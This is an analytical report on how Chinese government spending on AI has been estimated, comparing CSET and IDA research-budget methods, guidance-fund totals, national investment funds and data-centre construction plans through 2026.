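The Guangzhou Science and Technology Bureau's draft plan for 2024 to 2026, *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）（征求意见稿）*, proposed supporting large new computing centres by buying shares in them or paying part of the interest on their loans. It limited this support to 10 million yuan per project. Analysts who count only grants would miss both kinds of support.

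Tax relief is probably worth much more than vouchers to the largest developers. A profitable company that spends 10 billion yuan on R&D saves 2.5 billion through China's extra deduction, which is 5,000 times the voucher limit in Beijing's sub-centre. The government loses that revenue but doesn't record it as spending. The United States also gives tax breaks for R&D, so a fair comparison would include both countries' tax breaks or neither's.

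Discounted electricity can be even harder to trace. If officials get a state power company to charge a data centre less, the cost falls on the power company or its other customers and may never appear in a government budget.

### The same faults in American figures

American totals also depend on what officials label as AI. In endnotes, Acharya and Arnold cite a Bloomberg Government count that put the Pentagon's planned AI research at $4 billion for 2020, up from about $1.4 billion the year before. Some of that increase may have been new work, but totals can also rise when officials start describing existing projects as AI. The two figures do not show how much came from each.

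Spending is still hard to count from contracts. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that at a 2019 Stanford workshop, the researcher Michael Page estimated US government investment in AI from transactions, solicitations and budgets. One project can appear in all three, as a payment, a request for bids and a planned expense. Contract descriptions are also unreliable. A supplier may call ordinary software AI to help sell it, which makes the total too high, while a contract for image recognition may never mention AI, which makes the total too low.

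The United States has an official estimate of its spending on civilian AI research, which analysts can use to check their own counts, but Chinese budgets included no such figure in 2018.

### What China published in 2018 and what has appeared since

Outsiders could see a good deal of China's civilian research funding in 2018. The National Natural Science Foundation listed every grant on its website, with the title, amount, recipient and subject code. The subject codes included one for AI. The records contained mistakes. For example, one of the foundation's guides put 231 AI projects under systems science, an error that Colvin and colleagues confirmed from the individual grants.

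The science ministry published award notices for at least 62 of the Key R&D Programs, giving the recipient and size of each award. The notices covered 1,216 projects worth 22 billion yuan. For its large AI programme, the New Generation AI Megaproject, the ministry gave a total budget of 870 million yuan and later named 33 winning institutions, but did not say how much each received.

According to Luong, the foundation and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs many of the country's research institutes, still published budgets for 2023, of 42.8 billion and 170 billion yuan respectively. Those totals cover all fields of science. It is uncertain whether the science ministry still publishes the size of each Key R&D award. If it has stopped, nobody outside the government could repeat the 2018 count for those programmes.

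Newer data come mostly from cities and company registers. The registers show who owns a fund and how much capital it has on paper, which is how outsiders learned about the Nankai fund. A few cities also report AI spending separately. In 2025 Shanghai allocated 883.6 million yuan to companies turning research into products, including 76.7 million, or about 9 percent, for AI, according to the municipal government's list of allocations, *2025年高新技术成果转化专项资金分配结果*. This is better evidence than a fund target because the city had already allocated the money. But the AI figure may be too low, because the separate categories for cars, medicine and advanced equipment could include AI projects.

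## Estimates from research budgets

Two American research groups used the records from 2018 to estimate how much the Chinese government was spending on AI research. In December 2019 Acharya and Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put civilian spending at $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. Two months later Colvin and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, found only $138 million that they could compare with American figures. The two groups were asking different questions, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Both amounts are far below the figure people in Washington were quoting at the time.

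### The general's $70 billion

That number came from General Jamieson, who ran intelligence and surveillance for the US Air Force. At a breakfast in Washington, she forecast that spending on AI systems in China would grow from $12 billion in 2017 to at least $70 billion by 2020. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, she gave the forecast "to put this number into perspective" after saying that China wanted a domestic industry worth $150 billion by 2030. She was probably describing the whole market, including purchases by companies and other customers, rather than a government budget.

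Within days, Pawlyk (2018) repeated the figures in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*. By the end of 2019 they were widely used in Washington, though MIT Technology Review called their origin "something of a mystery".

Two market forecasts from 2017 may explain Jamieson's figures. In September 2017 the market research firm IDC (2017) predicted that spending on "cognitive and artificial intelligence (AI) systems" would total $12.0 billion that year. Jamieson gave the same number for the same year in almost the same words, but IDC's forecast covered the whole world. Merrill Lynch, an American brokerage, expected the market for AI-based analytics to reach $70 billion by 2020, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Merrill Lynch's Top Picks in Robot and AI Stocks* (2017). The matches may be coincidences, and nobody seems to have shown that Jamieson's staff used either forecast.

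Jamieson's prediction that China alone would spend $70 billion in 2020 looks odd beside IDC's forecast that the entire world would spend $57.6 billion on AI systems in 2021. The uses covered in IDC's *Cognitive and Artificial Intelligence Systems Worldwide Spending Through 2021* include automated customer service and medical diagnosis. A bank that bought a chatbot would add to such a total, even if no government spent money and no scientist did research.

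In February 2019 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) used a different method and also concluded that Chinese national and local spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". It pointed to at least two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan. Such pledges have the same faults as the Tianjin fund. Shanghai's 100 billion yuan fund, for example, opened in August 2019 with a tenth of its target.

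These claims affected policy. In November 2019 a US national commission on AI, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, said that China was investing more in AI than the United States. A much lower estimate would weaken the case for raising American spending to keep up, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*.

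### How CSET made its estimate

Acharya and Arnold started from the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which cover central and local government together. The ministry reported 64.9 billion yuan for basic research and 371.8 billion for applied research and experimental development. To estimate how much of each went to AI, they looked for programmes whose projects they could read, worked out AI's share of those projects, and applied that share to the whole budget line.

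The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, with AI's share measured in two ways. A search of a commercial grant database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the $3.8 billion in the database for that year. The foundation's own accounts list 139 million of the 11.15 billion yuan in its main grant programme under AI, or 1.2 percent. Adding 219 million for automation raises the share to 3.2 percent. The final estimate is a range of 1 to 3 percent.

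For applied and experimental work, they used the National Key R&D Programs. They collected 40 calls for proposals from October 2018 to August 2019, in which the science ministry offered 13.6 billion yuan for 594 sub-projects, and applied two tests.

- Under the strict test, the description had to mention AI, data mining, or intelligent systems or control. Only 22 sub-projects passed, or 3.7 percent.
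- Under the generous test, words such as "smart", "robot" or "autonomous" were enough, and they could appear in the description of either the sub-project or its parent programme. This let in 85 sub-projects, or 14.3 percent.

They had also planned to search for particular methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, but those searches found nothing because the sub-projects' headings did not include the technique the researchers should use.

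These percentages are shares of sub-projects, not of money. The calls gave a budget for each programme but not for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. If a programme had 300 million yuan and ten sub-projects, one of them about AI, they would count 30 million yuan as AI spending. The real amount might be 10 million yuan if the AI team was writing software while the other nine teams built expensive machines.

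AI's share of funding was 3 percent under the strict test and 13 percent under the generous one. Acharya and Arnold then lowered the higher figure to 10 percent, because many of the extra sub-projects involved robots, factories or infrastructure and would probably spend much of their money on hardware.

The rest is multiplication. The dollar amounts use their exchange rate of 6.9 yuan.

| Budget line | Budget (billion yuan) | AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) | In dollars |
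|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, low | 64.9 | 1% | 0.65 | $0.09 billion |
| Basic research, high | 64.9 | 3% | 1.95 | $0.28 billion |
| Applied and experimental, low | 371.8 | 3% | 11.15 | $1.62 billion |
| Applied and experimental, high | 371.8 | 10% | 37.18 | $5.39 billion |
| **All civilian R&D, low** | 436.7 | 2.7% | 11.80 | **$1.7 billion** |
| **All civilian R&D, high** | 436.7 | 9.0% | 39.13 | **$5.7 billion** |

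A much rougher allowance for military research brought their full range to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion.

### What CSET had to assume

Acharya and Arnold are open about how much they had to assume:

- The finance ministry's labels mean roughly what other countries mean by R&D. They checked this against the National Bureau of Statistics, whose total for 2017 was 349 billion yuan, compared with the ministry's 396 billion.
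- The science foundation's grants are typical of all basic research. The foundation supplied 40 to 47 percent of that budget line. AI terms also appeared in the titles or abstracts of 3.2 percent of Chinese academic articles published in 2018, which is close to their upper figure.
- The Key R&D Programs are typical of all applied research and experimental development.
- Money offered in calls from late 2018 and 2019 was divided between subjects in much the same way as money spent in 2018.
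- Every sub-project is either entirely about AI or not about AI at all.
- Sub-projects in the same programme receive equal amounts.
- The keywords in a short description show what the researchers will actually do.

The estimate depends most on the Key R&D Programs, because applied and experimental work makes up about 95 percent of both the low and high totals. The money in the 40 calls was less than 4 percent of the budget line they are used to represent. That line probably includes other kinds of work with very different amounts of AI. Large state projects of the time included an airliner, a lunar lander and genetically modified crops.

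Lowering the figure from 13 percent to 10 took 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) off the top of the civilian range, which would otherwise have been about $7.3 billion. The reduction is as large as the whole low estimate for applied research. Acharya and Arnold had a sensible reason for the adjustment, but another analyst could just as reasonably have chosen 8 percent or 12.

As another rough check, they used the names and descriptions of 230 state key laboratories collected by Datenna, a Dutch consultancy. Fewer than 10 percent mentioned AI. This is consistent with their range, but it counts only laboratories that mentioned AI and doesn't measure laboratory budgets.

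Acharya and Arnold gave the applied figure "low certainty" and asked readers to treat their numbers only as rough orders of magnitude. They were saying that China's government spent billions of dollars on AI research, rather than hundreds of millions or tens of billions.

### Why tens of billions is unlikely

They were more confident about the upper limit, because the whole government research budget, 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion), was too small to plausibly include the sums people were quoting. Spending $20 billion on AI would have taken nearly a third of that budget, when China was also funding research on medicine, energy, farming, aircraft and spacecraft.

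Jamieson's $70 billion is larger than the entire government R&D budget. Her figure was for 2020, but adjusting for growth makes little difference. Government R&D spending grew by about 10 percent between 2017 and 2018. At that rate it would have reached roughly $77 billion in 2020, and $70 billion for AI would have taken up nine-tenths of it.

Acharya and Arnold think China is unlikely to have hidden research money on the scale required, because Chinese officials were under pressure to raise R&D spending and so had more reason to exaggerate it than to conceal it. Their argument is convincing for civilian research but less so for weapons research, where secrecy is normal.

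The limit applies only to R&D. The CNAS claim covered all the money that Chinese governments were spending to carry out their AI plans, which would include investment funds, buildings and equipment. CSET's estimate therefore does not disprove that claim, although pledges of 100 billion yuan are poor evidence for it. The estimate does disprove the version that spread in newspaper commentary, which treated the tens of billions as research spending and compared them with a few billion dollars of American research.

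### IDA's tests of comparability

Colvin and colleagues looked for Chinese figures that US officials could fairly compare with their government's count of civilian AI research. They applied four tests. The money had to come from the central government, support work mainly about AI, pay for R&D, and be likely to arrive. For the last test, they sorted spending into four grades: actual, estimated, budgeted and "aspirational". A new fund's target would usually be aspirational.

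Their definition of AI was narrower than CSET's. The US government divides its computing research into 11 categories and counts a project as AI only if no other category fits it better. For example, a robot that uses computer vision counts as robotics, and an AI system that protects a network counts as cybersecurity. Research on chips designed for neural networks does count as AI.

The table shows how much AI research Colvin and colleagues found and whether they could tell how much of each channel's money passed each test.

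| Channel | Central government money | Mainly AI | R&D | Likely to arrive | AI research found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | $32 million |
| National Key R&D Programs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | $24 million |
| New Generation AI Megaproject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | $82 million |
| Guidance funds | Partly | No | No | No | Not counted |

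The foundation's $32 million is the most reliable part of the estimate. Colvin and colleagues downloaded the foundation's list of grants and examined seven programmes, which made up about 70 percent of its direct funding. They counted five subject codes as AI: foundations of AI, machine learning, machine perception, language processing, and knowledge representation. They left out "intelligent systems and applications" because most of its sub-topics belonged in other American categories. Grants under the five codes totalled 210 million yuan, or 1 percent of the 21.5 billion yuan they examined.

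The largest part, the Megaproject's $82 million, is the least certain. Since the science ministry had not said how it would divide the 870 million yuan among 16 research tasks, Colvin and colleagues assumed that each task would receive the same amount. They judged ten of the tasks to be mainly about AI, so they counted ten-sixteenths of the budget, about 540 million yuan. They also assumed that the budget covered the project's full three to five years. Spread evenly over that time, the $82 million would be $16 million to $27 million a year.

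Adding the three channels gives $138 million.

### Why the $138 million is a minimum

Colvin and colleagues call their total a lower bound because it leaves out AI research inside projects that are mainly about something else, the part of the foundation's funding that they did not examine, and any Key R&D Programs missing from their list. It also leaves out the money that winners of Key R&D and Megaproject awards often have to add themselves. Some winners are public institutes, so part of that money also comes from the government, but nobody publishes the amounts.

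Colvin and colleagues also left out the regular funding that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and public universities receive without having to compete for it, some of which pays for AI research. They excluded defence research and most local programmes too. They could find project guides for only four of the large state Megaprojects, and their total includes only one Megaproject.

The foundation and the Key R&D Programs cover only about a tenth of the government's civilian R&D. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could examine the rest in the same detail, and that a credible national total was therefore impossible.

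Extrapolating from the visible tenth could also bias the total. For example, the estimate would be too high if AI made up a larger share of spending in that tenth than in the rest.

CSET's *China's AI Spending Difficult to Compare, Harder to Assess*, a summary of the IDA study, rightly warns that China may spend more than the $138 million. But it goes too far in saying that no comparisons are possible and that China is certainly obscuring the numbers on purpose. Colvin and colleagues found the foundation's figures fully comparable with the American total for civilian AI research, and the rest of the budget is opaque at least partly because China's accounts were not designed to track AI.

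### Where the two studies really disagree

The studies' estimates for basic research are close, but for the Key R&D Programs, IDA's estimate of the AI share is less than a quarter of CSET's lowest figure.

| | Acharya and Arnold | Colvin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation: funding examined | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Foundation: AI share | 1.1% to 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Key R&D Programs: funding examined | $2.1 billion | $3.3 billion |
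| Key R&D Programs: AI share | 3% to 13% | 0.7% |

Nearly all of this gap comes from the definition of AI. If Colvin and colleagues had counted the 33 projects they placed under other headings as well as the 11 they accepted as AI, the share would have been 3.5 percent, just above CSET's strict figure. The two groups read different sets of documents, so this agreement is good evidence that CSET's strict figure measures something real, but it measures research that involves AI or related technology rather than research mainly about AI.

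The choice of definition greatly affects the national total. Applying IDA's shares in CSET's calculation gives 0.65 billion yuan for basic research (1 percent of 64.9 billion) and 2.6 billion for applied and experimental work (0.7 percent of 371.8 billion), or about 3.3 billion yuan ($470 million) in total. IDA rejects this kind of extrapolation, so the result only illustrates how much CSET's estimate depends on its definition. Still, it shows that spending could have been below CSET's range. Under a strict definition, China's government may have spent less than $1 billion on civilian AI research in 2018.

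The definition can determine which country appears to be ahead. The US government requested $654 million for civilian projects mainly about AI in 2020, more than the narrower Chinese figure of $470 million. Including AI research in other categories raises the American figure to $973 million, but CSET's broader Chinese estimate starts at $1.7 billion. None of these comparisons is quite fair, because the American figures are two years later and cover only federal money, while CSET's include Chinese provinces and cities. Even so, they cast doubt on any claim that either country has a large lead.

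IDA's criticism is much less damaging to CSET's upper limit. If AI accounts for 5 percent of the tenth of the budget that outsiders can examine, the national total still depends on AI's share of the other nine-tenths.

| AI share of the hidden 90% | Total AI research spending |
|---|---|
| 1% | $0.9 billion |
| 5% | $3.2 billion |
| 10% | $6.0 billion |
| 35% | $20 billion |

Spending on AI could reach $20 billion only if more than a third of the research money that nobody can examine went to it. Nothing in either study suggests a share near that. Because that money is hidden, it is impossible to choose between $1 billion and $6 billion, but that range is much narrower than in the public debate in 2019, when figures differed by tens of billions.

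Even with better data, this method could not measure the quality of the research, since a weak project can cost as much as a strong one. It also leaves out tax relief, state investment in companies and most of the cost of data centres, which may matter more to a developer such as DeepSeek than any research grant.

### Newer data

In 2019 Acharya and Arnold wrote that CSET would keep refining the estimate in the coming months, but neither CSET nor IDA appears to have repeated its calculation with data from after 2020. The 2018 figures are therefore still the most detailed available for civilian research. They describe a budget from before ChatGPT, and anyone using them to estimate spending in 2025 has to guess how both the budget and AI's share of it have changed.

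Chinese government R&D spending rose by about 90 percent between 2013 and 2023, to $133 billion, while American government R&D spending rose by 12 percent, to $155 billion, according to Caixin Global's *China Poised to Overtake US as Top Public Science Funder* (2026). These figures are adjusted for lower prices in China, so comparing the $133 billion directly with CSET's $63 billion would not show that spending doubled in five years.

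AI's share of basic research has probably grown too. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the science foundation's grants in its AI discipline from 2018 to 2024 and found that the 2024 total was 1.55 times the 2018 total. The foundation's overall spending, which was 30.7 billion yuan in 2018, rose more slowly, though sources disagree about how much. For 2023, China Daily's *China's science foundation funds 31b yuan in research in 2023* (2024) gives 31.8 billion, while Luong cites a budget of 42.8 billion, probably because the two totals cover different costs. Depending on which 2023 figure is comparable with the 2018 one, AI's share of the foundation's money rose by between a tenth and a half.

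Even the larger increase, which raises the top share for basic research from 3 percent to 4.5 percent, would have added only about $140 million to CSET's 2018 total of $5.7 billion. This part of the calculation is easy to update because other researchers publish yearly figures for the same grants. *Acceptance and Funding Status of Artificial Intelligence Discipline Projects* covers 2024. Applied research affects the total far more, but updating that estimate would require reading hundreds of new sub-project descriptions.

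Anyone repeating CSET's estimate today would also need new keywords. CSET's 2019 list includes "random forest" and "support vector machine" but not "large language model" or "generative AI", and in December 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China announced projects specifically on generative AI. Mishra and colleagues also warned that some older programmes may have acquired AI keywords.

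Classifying each project as either entirely AI or not AI has also become harder to defend, because scientists in most fields now use AI. A chemistry team might spend a tenth of its grant on a model that predicts reactions and the rest on laboratory work. CSET's generous test could count the whole grant as AI spending, while IDA's would count none of it.

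## Estimates from state investment funds and construction

Estimates of Chinese public AI spending reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars when analysts count state investment in companies and the construction of data centres. The state spends far more on these than on AI research grants, so a large figure could be accurate. But many of the best-known estimates cover several years, several industries, or private as well as state investment.

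### Where the $184 billion comes from

Chinese guidance funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Stanford HAI uses the figure to warn that comparisons of private investment understate what China spends. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) produced the estimate in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* by trying to trace each fund's money to the companies that ultimately received it.

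The economists began with 1,863 government funds, mostly from the lists of two Chinese data companies, Zero2IPO and CVSource. They looked up the funds in Tianyancha, a database of company registrations that records past and present shareholders. Because the funds put 73 percent of their money into other funds, the economists followed the shareholdings through as many as four layers, stopping when they reached a company that makes goods or sells services. They identified 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies, and accounted for more than 90 percent of the money.

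To identify AI companies, they searched the business descriptions in the registrations for keywords, including "machine learning" and "computer vision" but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million of the 80 million companies in the database matched, and government funds had invested in 9,623 of those.

The keyword search counted far more companies as AI companies than most people would. In October 2026 China's industry ministry put the number of AI companies at just over 6,600, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). The keyword search found more than 200 times as many, and they had produced less than one piece of software each on average. The companies with government investors were more substantial, and those that Beraja and colleagues compared in detail had produced about 20 software products each by 2023.

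The $184 billion includes every dollar that the funds invested in a matching company, however the company used it. A firm that installs conveyor belts could match "automation" without using any machine learning. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) finds that government investors favour manufacturing more than private ones do, which makes such errors more likely. The $184 billion is therefore best understood as investment in companies with some connection to AI or automation.

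### How the total changed as others repeated it

Beraja and colleagues also give a total of $912 billion for all industries. They describe it in one place as the amount the funds invested in the decade to mid-2023, and in another as the funds' total capital. The second description is more likely to be correct, because the total is close to the 6.51 trillion yuan ($940 billion) that guidance funds had raised, according to a 2023 Zero2IPO report cited in CSET's *In & Out of China*. Funds may not have invested all the money they raised.

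The AI share doesn't quite match the total either. Beraja and colleagues write that AI companies received 23 percent of the money invested, but 23 percent of $912 billion is $210 billion, not $184 billion. If $184 billion is 23 percent of the total, the funds had invested $800 billion. The other $112 billion could be money that the funds had not yet invested or that the economists could not trace.

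Other writers introduced larger errors. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, says that 23 percent of the money went to 1.4 million AI-related firms. In fact, fewer than 10,000 of those firms received any.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that the Chinese government has spent at least $200 billion on AI over the past decade, and probably more than $300 billion including chips and other related industries. According to *The Race for Global Domination in AI*, the article that reports these estimates, they use data from a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which also published the paper by Beraja and colleagues. The $210 billion above would explain the $200 billion figure. The $300 billion figure may count some money twice, because makers of computers, chips and electronics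 are among the main recipients of guidance-fund money, and those that mention AI in their registrations are already included in the $200 billion.

A task force at the same think tank reported a much higher figure, $900 billion over a decade, for China's spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, according to HSToday's *U.S.–China Technology Competition Intensifies as Beijing Invests $900 Billion*. If this is the same figure as the $912 billion, it also includes investments in every other industry.

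The annual average depends heavily on the period.

| Figure | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues, whole period | $184 billion | 23.5 | $7.8 billion |
| The same total, if the funds invested all of it in the last ten years | $184 billion | 10 | $18.4 billion |
| Council on Foreign Relations, AI | $200 billion | 10 | $20 billion |
| Council on Foreign Relations, with chips and related industries | $300 billion | 10 | $30 billion |

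The second row is more accurate for recent years than the first. Local governments set up an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018, and the funds' AI investments grew steadily from 2015. But the number of new funds then fell to about 115 a year, and the data stop in mid-2023, so extending the trend to 2026 would be unreliable. These sums also include money from the state enterprises, banks and other partners that invest alongside governments.

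The guidance funds' $184 billion was also spread across 9,623 companies, an average of about $19 million each. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first round, nearly 400 times that average. The guidance-fund total therefore shows that the Chinese state supports AI widely, but it is weak evidence of how much the state supports frontier models.

Estimates of research spending and investment both leave out government purchases of AI. Beraja and colleagues estimate in a footnote that the Chinese government buys $5.6 billion of AI a year.

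### What guidance funds aim for and what they have

Totals for guidance funds differ widely depending on whether they use the funds' targets or the money raised or promised.

| Date | Number of funds | Target (trillion yuan) | Raised or committed (trillion yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11 | 4.76 raised | Luong and colleagues |
| End of 2021 | More than 1,800 | 10.18 | not given | Wei and colleagues |
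| End of 2024, without infrastructure partnerships | 2,023 | 10.39 | 6.44 committed | Wang |
| End of 2024, all funds | 2,178 | not given | 7.7 committed | Wang |

The funds had raised 43 percent of their combined target in early 2020 and had commitments for 62 percent by the end of 2024. Some of that increase may come from counting commitments instead of money raised. The 2025 figure of more than 13 trillion yuan is closer to the funds' targets than to the sums committed, so it may include money the funds only hoped to raise.

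### Three national funds

**The National AI Industry Investment Fund** has the clearest connection to AI. Officials have not published how long it will last or how much of its 60 billion yuan investors have paid in. If the money were spread over ten years, a common limit for guidance funds, it would come to 6 billion yuan ($0.9 billion) a year. The fund seems to have invested more slowly so far, since the investments Sina traced come to 3.1 billion yuan (about $450 million) a year.

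**The national venture capital guidance fund** has the largest headline figure but probably matters least to frontier developers. The AI Index lists it as a "$138 billion state VC fund", though the state itself contributes only about a tenth of that.

The fund will invest for ten years and collect its returns over the next ten, according to asiabits' *Beijing's new VC blueprint*. It can invest in chips, quantum technology, biotechnology, aerospace, brain–computer interfaces and 6G as well as AI. At least 70 percent must go to young companies, and the target for a single investment is less than 50 million yuan, which is a thousandth of DeepSeek's first round.

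Its three regional funds may be smaller than the reported 50 billion yuan each, since Wang found that their registered capital ranged from about 30 billion to 47 billion yuan. By mid-2026 they had signed over 25 deals across all the fields they invest in. If each deal were worth 50 million yuan, 25 deals would total 1.25 billion yuan.

The third phase of the Big Fund, China's chip fund, is much larger than the AI fund. It has about 284 billion yuan in addition to the money it put into the AI fund. The AI share of that sum is unknown, because the same chip factory may supply data centres, phones and washing machines.

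The next table assumes that each fund receives all its capital and invests it evenly over ten years.

| Fund | Headline (billion yuan) | State-backed capital (billion yuan) | Average per year (billion yuan) | Likely AI part per year (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | 60 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| National venture fund | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.3, at the 23% that Beraja and colleagues found |
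| Third chip fund | 344 | 284 | 28.4 | Anywhere from 0 to 28.4 |

The headline figures total 1.4 trillion yuan (more than $200 billion). Annual AI spending is between 8.3 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and 36.7 billion yuan ($5.4 billion), depending on how much of the chip money is counted as AI. Ten years may also be too short a period over which to average the chip fund. Wang writes that guidance funds nominally have horizons of 15 to 20 years, and over 15 years the fund would average only 19 billion yuan a year.

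Local funds would add to this, but many are small. 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*, lists funds that opened around September 2026. One in Shenzhen has a ten-year life and a target of 2 billion yuan, with 600 million in its first phase. Over ten years, the first phase would average 60 million yuan ($9 million) a year. The fund covers information technology and advanced equipment as well as AI and robots.

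### Bank of America's $56 billion

Construction costs more than shares in start-ups. In June 2025 Bank of America forecast that China's capital expenditure on AI would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) that year, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). The top of that range would be 48 percent more than in 2024, which implies that spending in 2024 was about 470 billion yuan. The bank expected as much as 400 billion yuan to come from "government", up to 172 billion from the big internet companies, and the rest from telecoms operators and special-purpose bonds.

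The widely quoted $56 billion comes from the 400 billion yuan figure, which was the top of the bank's range. In its summary, Tech Wire Asia (2025) stated it as a plain prediction that government funding would "dominate at $56 billion".

Neither account defines "government", and the list of other sources makes its meaning harder to guess. China's three big telecoms operators are state-owned, and local governments issue special-purpose bonds to pay for public projects. If the bank's "government" category excludes both, it is unclear where 400 billion yuan could come from. That sum is nearly a third of the 1.24 trillion yuan that the government budgeted for all science and technology in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). That budget also has to cover every other scientific field, so most of the 400 billion would need another source,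 such as state funds, state enterprises or bank loans.

A government forecast may explain Bank of America's $56 billion estimate of government spending. In January 2025 the planning agency, the data bureau and the industry ministry issued guidelines for national data infrastructure, and officials projected that the work would bring about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). That averages 400 billion yuan a year, which matches the bank's figure. If the bank's analysts used this projection, their "government" spending was the total investment officials hoped for from all sources, including private companies. The match could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to treat the $56 billion as money from the Chinese budget.

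Another forecast suggests lower government spending. China Banking News reported that researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the big technology companies and the three telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. Under Bank of America's forecast, the same companies could supply at most 300 billion. If Zhang's team was right about the companies and the bank was right about the total, all government sources together would supply only 110 billion to 210 billion yuan ($15 billion to $29 billion). This is only a rough check, because the two teams may have defined AI investment differently.

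Bank of America does not seem to have published a similar breakdown for 2026.

### The building plans of 2026

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan by Chinese planners, still at an early stage, to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the chips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the money would come mainly from central government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital.

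Trivium China dismissed the story as old news because officials had given the same figure of 2 trillion yuan 18 months earlier, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In 2025, officials were projecting the investment their guidelines would lead to across the whole economy. According to Bloomberg's sources, the 2026 figure excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. If they are right, 2 trillion yuan is now the size of a programme that the state will mostly pay for, which would be a big change.

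In July the planning agency's spokesperson gave a total twice as large, expecting 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The spokesperson also said that such development relied mainly on enterprises. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because many of those enterprises could be state-owned, as China Mobile is.

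| Figure | Average per year | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America's "government" part, 2025 | Up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) | Not defined |
| Officials' projection of January 2025 | 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | Not specified |
| Bloomberg's draft plan, 2026 | 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | Mostly the state, with some loans and private capital |
| Planning agency, July 2026 | 800 billion yuan ($118 billion) | Mainly enterprises, including state-owned ones |

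Estimates higher than these probably include other infrastructure. Bloomberg reports that the total could reach at least 5 trillion yuan if planners add the power grid. The grid and the construction counted here are both part of a larger programme, Six Networks, which also covers water, pipes and logistics. Government bonds, policy banks, private investors and companies fund the programme, according to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026).

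If the plan Bloomberg reported goes ahead as described, public spending on data centres could approach $59 billion a year, several times any estimate of public spending on AI research. Not all of it would be for AI, because data centres also store hospital records and run payment systems. The annual figure is an average over the five years to 2030, so it doesn't show how much the state had spent by the end of 2026.

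### Whether the money is wasted

Wang argues that the Chinese system wastes money mainly because investors want results too soon and all back the same thing.

The top-level funds can wait 15 or 20 years for a return, but an intermediary between them and the company often wants results within three to five. Redemption clauses, which let investors demand that their shares be bought back, are a large part of the problem. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable for the buyback, and investors have had founders placed on a national blacklist of debtors when they could not pay. Guidance from China's highest court also requires investors to use these rights within six months, so each has a reason to demand repayment before the others do. Founders therefore have good reason to avoid research that would take five years and might fail.

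Local governments and companies herd into an industry after Beijing names it a priority. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots, and provinces and cities soon set up their own plans and funds. Within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. In the first nine months of 2025, start-ups making robots and other AI for physical machines raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds.

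Chinese cities have kept opening AI funds. Wuhan opened its first city-level AI fund in June 2026, with 1 billion yuan and a focus on humanoid robots, according to 姚's column that month. By September Shenyang, a northern industrial city, had a fund of the same size for AI in physical machines. Cities also compete for the same companies. *The Race for Global Domination in AI* reports that Chengdu put $42 million into Zhipu to bring a model-training centre to the city.

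Data centres are the most expensive example of spending that overstates what AI developers gained. Chinese planners wanted to send heavy computing work to western provinces, where power is cheap. Investors proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, but many were outside those provinces. Many centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers scrapped more than 100 projects. A centre that cost 1 billion yuan but runs at 25 percent of capacity does as much computing as a fully used one that cost 250 million.

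One reason for the surplus may be that officials build what they know how to build. Matty Zhao, a Bank of America analyst, said that since better chips depend on technical progress, the government could begin with "what they're good at". Buildings and power lines are of little use to an AI developer if the chips inside are poor or the software to share them is missing. The planned national computing network is partly meant to make the chips easier to share.

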